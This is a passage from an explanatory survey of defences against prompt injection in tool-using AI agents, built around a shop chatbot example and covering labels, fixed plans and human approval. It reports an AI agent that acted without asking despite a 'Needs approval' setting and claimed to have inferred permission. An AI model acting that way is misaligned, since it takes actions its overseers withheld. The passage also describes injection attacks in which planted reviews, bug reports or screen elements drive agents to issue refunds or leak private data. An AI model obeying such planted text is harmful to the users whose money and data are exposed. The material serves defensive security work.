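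They also argue that existing tests make fixed plans look better than they are, because only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo need a plan or policy that changes during the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, however, think that an e-mail and calendar assistant would very rarely need to choose its actions based on untrusted text. The two views are compatible, since sending a schedule to a colleague is much more predictable than repairing a program.

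Developers can write alternatives into the plan, such as "if the call fails, look up the new address". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer. The planning model prepares branches in advance, and the agent chooses among them based on what is on the screen, without passing those observations to the planning model. But like a dishonest answer to a yes-or-no question, a fake button that an attacker puts on the screen can lead the agent down a branch that is valid but harmful. This attack is called branch steering.

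Nobody can list every possible failure in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how an agent that plans without reading the screen could recover from an unexpected state without weakening its trust boundary.

Another approach is to plan only one step ahead. Each time the agent in *ActGuard* (2026) chooses an action, it also predicts which tools it might need next. An audit compares the next call with that prediction before the call runs. The audit uses the prediction as a reference, not an allow list, so the agent can still react to something unexpected. However, the agent bases the prediction on the conversation so far, so an attacker's text from an earlier step might influence it too.

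Xiang and colleagues would let the plan change, but only if a judging model approves. That model would see a structured description of the change, such as the old and new web addresses, but not the page that prompted it. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each expected response. For example, the program could accept a company's revenue only if it comes from the right cell of a table and consists of digits, commas and points.

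They accept that this gives up any complete guarantee and aim to make attacks harder. That may be the best aim for a general-purpose assistant. But the approving model still has to decide whether a new address is legitimate, and an attacker can choose one that looks legitimate.

*ORBIT* (2026) describes a looser version of the two-model design, in which the planning model reads the quarantined model's summary as ordinary text. The planning model can then adapt to almost anything, but if an attacker gets an instruction copied into the summary, that instruction reaches the model that can call the tools.

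The shop can avoid that risk because its developers can write a fixed plan and a policy for each common task. A coding assistant has no comparable list of tasks.

Mainstream tools already include some of these ideas. Most model providers can force a model's output into a fixed format, which Jacob and colleagues used for their restricted answers, and the flows that developers write in NeMo Guardrails work much like an action selector. But well-known products have also run without separating untrusted text from the choice of action, as Copilot did before Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw.

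An attack that year on an agent connected to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, followed the same pattern. A stranger's public bug report led the agent to publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). In Dongol's model of the attack, withdrawing the pull-request tool before the agent read the report stopped the leak. Withdrawing the tool would also have stopped the agent from proposing a fix for the bug, which the user may well have wanted.

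## Tracking trust with labels on data

Withdrawing tools whenever the chatbot reads a stranger's text inconveniences honest customers, because most of the calls this blocks are harmless. Software can block fewer harmless calls if it tracks which data a stranger could have written and which data is private. Developers can track this roughly, for a whole session, or precisely, for each value.

### Two rules for a whole session

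Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can plant instructions in the content, and such an agent may follow them, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. An agent can send data just by loading an image or showing the user a link, because a web address can contain stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this problem. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the way data got out, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources.

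The shop's chatbot has all three features, since it looks up orders, reads reviews and sends e-mail. If the shop removed the e-mail tool and kept outside links and images out of the chatbot's replies, a malicious review could no longer make the chatbot leak a customer's order history to the reviewer. The review could still trigger a refund on a working kettle, a risk outside Willison's warning, which covers only stolen data.

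Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the refund as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. A refund changes state, so the shop's chatbot would break this rule even without its e-mail tool. To comply, the shop could keep reviews out of the chat, remove the order look-up, or have someone confirm each refund and e-mail. Meta also allows an agent to swap properties during a session if this prevents an attack from being completed. The chatbot could discuss reviews first and then, when the customer asks about her order, switch to the look-up and go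 without the refund and e-mail tools for the rest of the chat.

Neither rule covers attacks that damage the shop's own records without sending anything out. Suppose the shop runs a second chatbot that reads reviews and corrects the product pages when customers point out wrong measurements. It can't look up orders or contact anyone. Willison's warning doesn't apply to it, and it has only two of Meta's properties. But a malicious review could make it cut the price of every kettle to £1 or delete a rival's products.

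Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful impact on an agent with this pair of properties. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected that such an agent can do harm even without private data, though he admitted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta could reply that the product database is a sensitive system, which would give the second chatbot all three properties. But almost any system an attacker wants to change is sensitive in this sense, so the rule would then ban changing anything after reading untrusted text.

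### How labels combine

Information-flow control is more precise because it labels individual pieces of data. Denning (1976) described a general model of it with objects that hold information (such as files or program variables), processes that move information between them, and security classes, which correspond to the labels here. The model also has a rule for combining two classes and a rule for when information in one class may flow into another.

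The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single lowest label at or above both. Systems for agents often use two lattices, one for integrity (how far the system may rely on the data) and one for confidentiality (who may see it):

trusted ⊑ untrusted  
public ⊑ secret

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from the label on the left to the label on the right, but not back. "Untrusted" is the higher label because it brings more restrictions, just as "secret" does. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. This operation is called a join and has the symbol ⊔:

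trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted  
public ⊔ secret = secret

Suppose a customer asks about the kettle's reviews and then about her order, so a review and her order record both enter the model's prompt.

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle review | Untrusted | Public |
| Order 4417 | Trusted | Secret |
| Prompt containing both | Untrusted | Secret |

The prompt is now more restricted than the review or the order alone, because the review might contain instructions to leak details from the order. Anything the model writes from this prompt gets the same two labels, since any part of the prompt may have influenced it.

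The label "secret" is too crude for the shop, because the customer may read her own order but her neighbour may not. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) suggest labelling each piece of data with the set of people who may read it. When two pieces are combined, only people in both sets may read the result. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one file and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

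### Checking a refund and an e-mail

The labels have no effect until code compares them with a policy. The shop could adapt two rules from Costa and colleagues:

```
refund(order_id, amount):
    the call and both arguments must be trusted

send_email(recipient, subject, text):
    the call and the recipient must be trusted
    the recipient must be allowed to read the subject and text
```

The review contains an instruction for chatbots to refund the customer's latest order, and the model calls `refund(4417, 30)`. The call would pass the gateway's other checks because the order is hers and she paid £30. The label check blocks the call because the model wrote it from an untrusted prompt. If the chatbot had read only the order, the prompt would still be trusted and the refund would go through. Confidentiality doesn't matter for refunds because the payment provider already has the payment details.

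An e-mail that sends the user's order history to the reviewer fails both the confidentiality check and the trust check in the e-mail rule. An e-mail to her own address passes the confidentiality check but is still blocked because the call is untrusted. Blocking it protects her if the review has made the model add a link to a fake payment page, but it is an annoyance when the e-mail is harmless.

Suppose she hasn't asked about reviews and wants to send the receipt to her flatmate. The call is trusted, but the flatmate isn't on the list of people who may read the order. Costa and colleagues note that a developer could leave out the confidentiality rule in such cases, since the prompt contains no stranger's text and the user presumably meant to share the data. The shop would have to decide whether it agrees with that reasoning.

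They treat the user's own message as trusted, so the shop still needs its gateway's other checks against a dishonest customer.

### Hiding untrusted values from the planner

Giving the whole prompt one label blocks the same legitimate refunds as withdrawing the tools would. The chatbot can avoid this by keeping the review from the model that chooses the calls.

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, built f-secure, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. The planner, a model, writes one structured step at a time, and an executor that follows fixed rules runs it. A security monitor stores and labels the result, then gives the planner a reference such as "Data_output:1" and any trusted parts of the result. The planner can use the reference in a later step without receiving the untrusted text. If a step needs a summary of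 that text, the executor starts a separate model to write it.

The planner can read trusted results before it chooses the next step, so it can adapt its plan to them. In one example, a user asks the agent to notify her manager if any budget in her e-mails exceeds $1,000. The agent finds two e-mails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and an attacker's e-mail titled "The budgets". The monitor checks each e-mail separately and gives the planner only the two from colleagues, which contain enough information for the right decision.

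The monitor also applies the join rule to files. In another example, the agent appends an outside medical file to a trusted clinical file and sends the result to a doctor. The combined file is untrusted because part of it came from outside, so the planner can pass it on but can't read it.

Wu and colleagues prove that changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any sequence of steps:

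Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Here π is the sequence of steps and q is the user's request. Q₁ and Q₂ are two versions of all the information the system can reach. They contain the same trusted data, but their untrusted data may differ.

The guarantee covers the choice of steps but not the values that pass between them, so a review could still supply a false warranty address. f-secure has no confidentiality labels that could stop the customer's details from going to that address.

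FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, tracks both kinds of label and labels each argument separately. Much like the dual-model pattern, it puts values into variables, but only those that would raise the label of the planner's prompt. For example, if the shop's chatbot read the kettle's page, the planner would receive the price and description that staff wrote, with a variable name in place of each review.

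The e-mail rule can then treat the recipient's address and the text differently. If the customer wants a summary of the reviews, the planner uses trusted data to choose the e-mail tool and her address, and inserts the untrusted summary into the text through a variable. The rule allows this call, but it blocks a call if the recipient's address comes from a review. ToolFence's rules about the origin of arguments have a similar purpose, but FIDES works out a value's label from everything that went into it.

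FIDES also labels what a tool writes to storage. If the shop's chatbot saved a note after reading a malicious review, the note would be untrusted when a later chat loaded it. This could stop attacks such as SpAIware, which target a chatbot's memory.

The confidentiality guarantee covers data that moves directly into a call, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the chatbot makes. For example, if the chatbot sends a public leaflet only to customers with large orders, anyone who sees it send one learns that the customer's order was large. Blocking such leaks would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the chatbot had read private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

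### Replacing private values with references

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) hides private values instead of untrusted ones. Ma and Schmid assume that an attacker may control the model and all the software that runs the agent. A trusted gateway therefore stores each protected record and returns only a reference ID and a short summary.

In the shop, the model might receive the reference `ORDER_42` and the summary "one kettle, £30, delivered Tuesday". The model could put the reference into an e-mail but couldn't use it to get the full record. The reference works only for the right customer, session and destinations, and it expires.

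When the model proposes an e-mail, a policy engine checks the complete request and approves that exact version. A separate executor confirms that nothing has changed since the approval and that nobody has used the approval before. It replaces the reference with the record and sends the e-mail only after both checks pass. If an attacker changes the recipient after the approval, the executor refuses to send the e-mail.

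SecureClaw relies on the model having few secrets to leak and no direct way to act. It does not try to keep an attacker's instructions away from the model. Although it strips out some suspicious markers, a summary can contain up to 512 characters from each text field, which is enough for an instruction.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The table compares each system with an undefended agent. The task figures for f-secure come from a separate test without attacks, in which the agent answered questions about related records. The other task figures were measured under attack, and the FIDES figure is an average across four simulated workplaces.

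| System | Model | Attack benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-secure | GPT-4 Turbo | InjecAgent | 44.5% to 0% | 90.5% to 95.2% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 to 0 | 72.0% to 50.2% |
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 31.5% to 0.6% | 47.2% to 56.6% |
| SecureClaw | GPT-5.6 Luna | ASB | 64.6% to 0% | 13.8% to 83.6% |

Newer models have replaced the ones in the f-secure and FIDES tests, so the attack rates without a defence don't indicate how often attacks would succeed against a current chatbot. The zero rates with the defences should carry over better, because the design blocks the calls whichever model writes them. But they depend on correct labels, and both tests made labelling easy. Wu and colleagues marked every tool result in the attack test as untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked every field that at least one attack in the benchmark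 used, but a shop has no list of the fields attackers will use.

The f-secure task test doesn't measure how much less an agent can do when it can't read untrusted text, because the test's records were probably all trusted. Results also varied with the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the completion rate for tasks that needed several tools fell from 80% to 60%.

SecureClaw's main tests also used an old model. Ma and Schmid repeated the ASB test with newer models and again recorded no successful attack in 2,000 attempts on each. The 64.6% for an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna comes from direct injections, so it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's rates for hidden instructions. SecureClaw's high completion rate is partly due to the fixed hints its executor returns when it refuses a call, such as saving a draft instead of sending an e-mail. In a sample of 50 cases, these hints raised completion from 70% to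 86%.

On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, SecureClaw lowered GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 70.1% to 60.8%. The four attacks that got past SecureClaw all used actions that the policy allowed, three of them with the wrong person as the target. Ma and Schmid also ran CaMeL on the same benchmark, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 31.0% of the tasks under attack. They had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so its developers might have got better results.

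AgentLeak, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, measures leaks of private data more directly. Without a defence, private data leaked in 94.0% of 496 attacked scenarios, mostly through messages between agents. SecureClaw reduced this to 3.2%, and nearly all the remaining leaks were in the final answer to the user. Faramesh, which checks only actions, stopped every ASB attack, but agents using it still leaked as often as undefended agents, because blocking an e-mail doesn't remove a secret that one agent has already sent to another.

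### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only become stricter as data is combined, so one untrusted review can make a whole chat untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that had a single label for its prompt. Even without any attack, enforcing the policies cut the agent's task completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on its tasks in the Slack messaging service.

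Hiding untrusted values in variables recovered part of this loss. With the same policies, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. Many of the remaining banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables or looked up something it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, handled variables better, so newer models would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

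Hidden values can also lead the planner to a poor decision even when it breaks no rule. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner received the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This happened to be the right action, but a planner that sees only part of a record could just as easily be wrong.

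Labels also spread through storage. If the shop's chatbot adds a summary of each chat to the customer's record, any chat about reviews produces an untrusted summary. Later chats that load that summary also become untrusted, unless the software hides it from the planner. After a year, the chatbot might be unable to issue refunds to the shop's most regular customers. The shop could prevent this by storing the summary in a separate field with its own label and loading it only when needed.

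### Deciding when to lower a label

A useful system therefore needs a way to lower a label. Lowering "untrusted" to "trusted" is called endorsement, and lowering "secret" to "public" is called declassification. The lattice does not determine when either is safe, so somebody has to decide.

FIDES can base the decision on how much information a value can hold. A yes-or-no answer can hold less than a choice from a list, which can hold less than free text. The software records the value's type along with its label, and a policy may let an untrusted yes or no influence an action. Like the restricted answers that Jacob and colleagues use, such an answer can't carry instructions, but it may still be false.

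SecureClaw's summaries are a form of declassification. Fixed code writes them, without a model, and replaces e-mail addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens. Ma and Schmid tested the code on 122 pairs of records that differed in one secret. In 87 pairs the two summaries were identical, so they revealed nothing about the secret. In the other 35 they differed, mostly because the secret was in ordinary text, such as a person's name or a subject line, near the start of a field. A delivery note like "I'm in hospital until Friday" could therefore appear unredacted in a summary.

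The model should never relabel untrusted data as trusted, because a malicious review could cause it to do so wrongly. Instead, the shop could write a few narrow exceptions into code. For example, the code could mark a delivery status from the courier as trusted if it exactly matches a status on an allow list.

### Wrong labels and hidden authors

A system that enforces its labels perfectly will still fail if the labels are wrong. In the f-secure example, the user trusts e-mails from colleagues, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can send instructions that the system treats as trusted. Mail servers can often verify where a message came from, but this isn't evidence that its contents are safe.

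Ma and Schmid measured the effect of missing labels by leaving randomly chosen private fields unprotected. Private values leaked in 3.6% of attacked scenarios when 1% of these fields were unprotected, and in 17.1% when 20% were. Protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields by mistake caused no leaks, and the agents still completed about 82% of their tasks. The shop should therefore protect any field it is unsure about.

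Even a small error rate adds up when a task uses many fields. Ma and Schmid tested a detector that used field names, field types and the privacy instructions to choose which fields to protect. It found 99.2% of the private fields, but found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. A simpler method that protected fields more cautiously had no leaks in their test and completed 85.9% of the tasks.

A trusted database can also contain text that an attacker wrote. The shop's own software created order 4417, so it is reasonable to label the price and payment reference as trusted. But the customer typed the delivery instructions, and a gift message may come from someone else. If the whole of each order record is labelled as trusted, an assistant that later summarises the day's orders for staff will read free text from hundreds of strangers under that label.

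The label should therefore depend on who wrote each field, even if the shop stores all the fields in one table. In Meta's example of a coding agent with access to internal systems, the developers filter everything the agent reads by author. The shop would have to record the author whenever its software saves text, including when staff paste a customer's e-mail into an internal note. Its older records lack this information, so the shop should treat any free text in them as untrusted.

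## Human approval as a check on tool calls

When a label check blocks a refund because the model has read a stranger's review, the shop can still ask a person whether the refund should go ahead. Meta's rule and Progent both fall back on a person in this way. But approval is a real trust boundary only under four conditions:

1. The person sees the exact tool and arguments that will run.
2. Trusted code builds the display from the call itself, not from the model's summary of it.
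3. The approval covers that one call and nothing else.
4. The person has the time and the knowledge to refuse.

Developers can enforce the first three in code. The fourth depends on whom they ask, how often and about what.

### What the person sees

Suppose a malicious review makes the model try to e-mail a customer's order history to the reviewer. If the model also writes the approval request, the request may offer her a descaling guide, and she will probably accept. The dispatcher should instead hold the call and show her its arguments, including the recipient's full address, because an attacker can choose "Kettle Support" as his display name.

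When a chatbot asks a user to approve a tool call, her answer should reach the server through a button, without passing through the model. If she types "yes" in the chat instead, the server depends on the model's interpretation of what she agreed to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one test, it created an e-mail draft, then explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A draft does little harm, but a shop couldn't rely on such a setting for refunds.

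The server should also tie each approval to one call with fixed arguments and accept it only once. These checks would have stopped the forged approvals in Google's Agent Development Kit.

Even an accurate approval request can hide the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent put the raw invoice rows in the file it is preparing. When the agent requests approval to send this file, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

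The researchers tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
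| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This display may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. People who saw only the exact arguments still approved more than 40% of unsafe requests.

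Automated checks did better than human approval on calls that code could assess. In a separate test, a program tracked where each file came from and, without human approval, blocked calls that broke the user's limits or that it couldn't assess. With one agent, this cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs. It also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100.

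### Whose approval counts

A customer who tells the chatbot that management has approved a £900 refund will also press a button marked "Confirm £900 refund". The button describes the call accurately, her approval covers exactly that call, and she understands what she is approving. But she can't authorise the refund, because the money belongs to the shop. Her approval is evidence that she wants the refund, which doesn't establish that the shop owes it to her.

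Most research on approval assumes that the user is honest and the danger comes from elsewhere. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer-service agent can't rely on this assumption, because it serves many people with different goals and no user should set her own permissions. They cite a June 2026 report by the security journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

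The customer's approval is a useful check when the loss would be hers. She can judge at least as well as anyone at the shop whether a kettle manufacturer may have her name and address. Her approval also helps against the review that triggers a refund on a working kettle, because an honest customer who has only asked about descaling would probably refuse it, though some people would accept £30 they aren't owed.

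When the shop would bear the loss, a member of staff has to approve the tool call. She should see the order record, the courier's delivery status and the customer's earlier refunds, all fetched by code. If she sees only the model's summary of the conversation, a customer who has deceived the model may deceive her too.

NVIDIA's guidelines suggest a returns form that the model pre-fills and the customer corrects and submits herself. Submitting the form gives her approval, so no separate approval step is needed. The website's usual checks apply, and the chatbot needs no refund tool. The form doesn't stop a dishonest customer, but it only lets her request what she could already request on the website. A hurried customer may submit the wrong order number without noticing, so this works best for short forms.

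### How often people say yes

The best measurements of approval come from coding agents, which frequently ask users to approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of requests according to an earlier figure and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

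Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support a product that asks people for approval less often, and the testers were not risking their own files. People refused far more bad requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but half of the requests there were bad. A shop's staff would be in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, since they would handle many honest refund requests for each fraudulent one.

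Developers' own accounts also suggest approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests.

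Human approval is a weaker check when requests are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

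Some companies have responded by asking users for approval less often. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

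The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced. After improvements, it still missed 7% of a set of deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. It is a better filter than a tired user, but it has the same limits as other classifiers. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to give more thought to a few substantial questions than to a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than safety.

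### A planner that needs fewer approvals

Label-based policies can identify tool calls that are safe to run without a person's approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many approvals this avoids and built Prudentia, an agent that plans its work to need fewer.

They let an agent attempt a set of tasks and record the calls it makes in each, written τ. The number of calls that fail the policy check, and so need a person, is v(τ). They then calculate two measures:

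HITL load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks  
TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k

"HITL" stands for "human in the loop" and "TCR" for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when it can ask for approval as often as necessary. Earlier studies usually compared a protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent's TCR@∞. This exaggerated how much protection reduces task completion, because it ignored the approvals that a careful user would have to give the unprotected agent.

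Prudentia is built on FIDES, Microsoft's label system. Fixed code still checks every call and decides when to ask a person, and the planning model can't change either. But in FIDES the model plans without knowing the policies, so it may read an untrusted e-mail unnecessarily and then need approval for everything that follows. Prudentia changes this in three ways:

- The tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the model keeps track of the label on its own prompt.
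- Before opening a variable that holds untrusted text, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
- The model can ask the user to endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted, or open it without asking and accept an untrusted prompt.

Suppose an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The agent has to ask for approval once if the user endorses the e-mail, and ten times otherwise. If the user only wants a summary, the agent can open the e-mail without endorsement and without asking for approval, because no consequential call follows.

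Each agent ran five times on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, and the table gives the averages with GPT-5. The basic agent asks for human approval before every consequential call. The second agent adds labels but doesn't hide untrusted text.

| Agent | Approvals needed (HITL load) | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
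| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Adding labels to the basic agent cut approvals by more than a fifth without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia's gain over FIDES was smaller with older reasoning models. With o4-mini, approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, and completion with unlimited approvals fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES, needing 23.8 approvals instead of 7.8 and completing 42.5% of tasks without approval instead of 50.3%. Planning around a policy, as Prudentia does, evidently requires a fairly capable model.

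WASP is a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of its attacks diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no human approvals. However, the tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, without needing to read a stranger's text.

The planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs.

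Michael and Roesner's criticism that Prudentia asks too much of its users seems harsh, since the agent needed about seven approvals in a run of 97 tasks. A more serious problem is that no people took part in the tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approval requests and assumed that a person would approve legitimate calls and stop attacks, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

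Asking the user fewer questions should make that assumption more realistic, but endorsement also makes each mistake more serious, because a user who endorses an e-mail without noticing an injected instruction removes the check from all the calls that follow. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the question to future work. They also trust the user, so the shop couldn't let a customer endorse text that leads to a refund, though a member of staff could endorse a supplier's page.

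### Which of the shop's actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns (2026)* suggests sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The chatbot's operator should also consider who would bear the loss, because this determines whose approval to seek.

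| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Who bears the loss? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a help page or reviews | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Automatic |
| Look up the customer's own order | Nothing to undo | The customer, if details leak | Automatic |
| E-mail a standard receipt to her registered address | No | Almost nobody | Automatic |
| Send her details to a manufacturer listed in the shop's records | No | The customer | She confirms |
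| Refund up to £150, within the gateway's limits | Sometimes | The shop | She confirms, and the gateway checks |
| Refund over £150, within the gateway's limits | Sometimes | The shop | Staff confirm |
| Refund more than she paid, or refund another customer's order | Sometimes | The shop | Never |
| E-mail any other address | No | The customer or the shop | Never |

"Never" means the chatbot can't take the action even with someone's approval. If staff want to pay a customer extra as an apology, they can use their own system. The ban keeps a persuasive customer from turning an impossible refund into a request that a busy employee might approve. It also follows NVIDIA's advice to avoid lasting changes that a service doesn't need.

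The £150 limit comes from a rough calculation. It assumes that a review costs the shop £1.50 in staff time, one refund request in 50 is fraudulent, and staff catch half of the fraudulent ones. Reviewing a refund of £v then saves £(0.02 × 0.5 × v) on average, which exceeds £1.50 when v is above 150. If tired staff catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit rises to about £550. Adding more reviews could tire staff and make each review less worthwhile.

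An attacker who learns a fixed approval limit can also avoid review by requesting several refunds just below it, such as £149 each. The gateway should add up each customer's refunds over a month and refer the customer to staff when the total passes the limit.

Yan (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. She had 113 people without software jobs supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in a group that was asked about every action individually.

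Sorting actions in advance therefore gave these people less protection, mainly because they left most decisions until later. The shop's developers could make the same mistake by putting every awkward case under "staff confirm". Unlike Yan's participants, they can test their rules on past refunds to see how many requests each rule would produce. If staff approve nearly everything in a category, the developers should find out whether the requests are harmless or staff have stopped reading them. Harmless requests can be approved automatically. If staff have stopped reading, the shop needs fewer requests or a stricter rule in the gateway.
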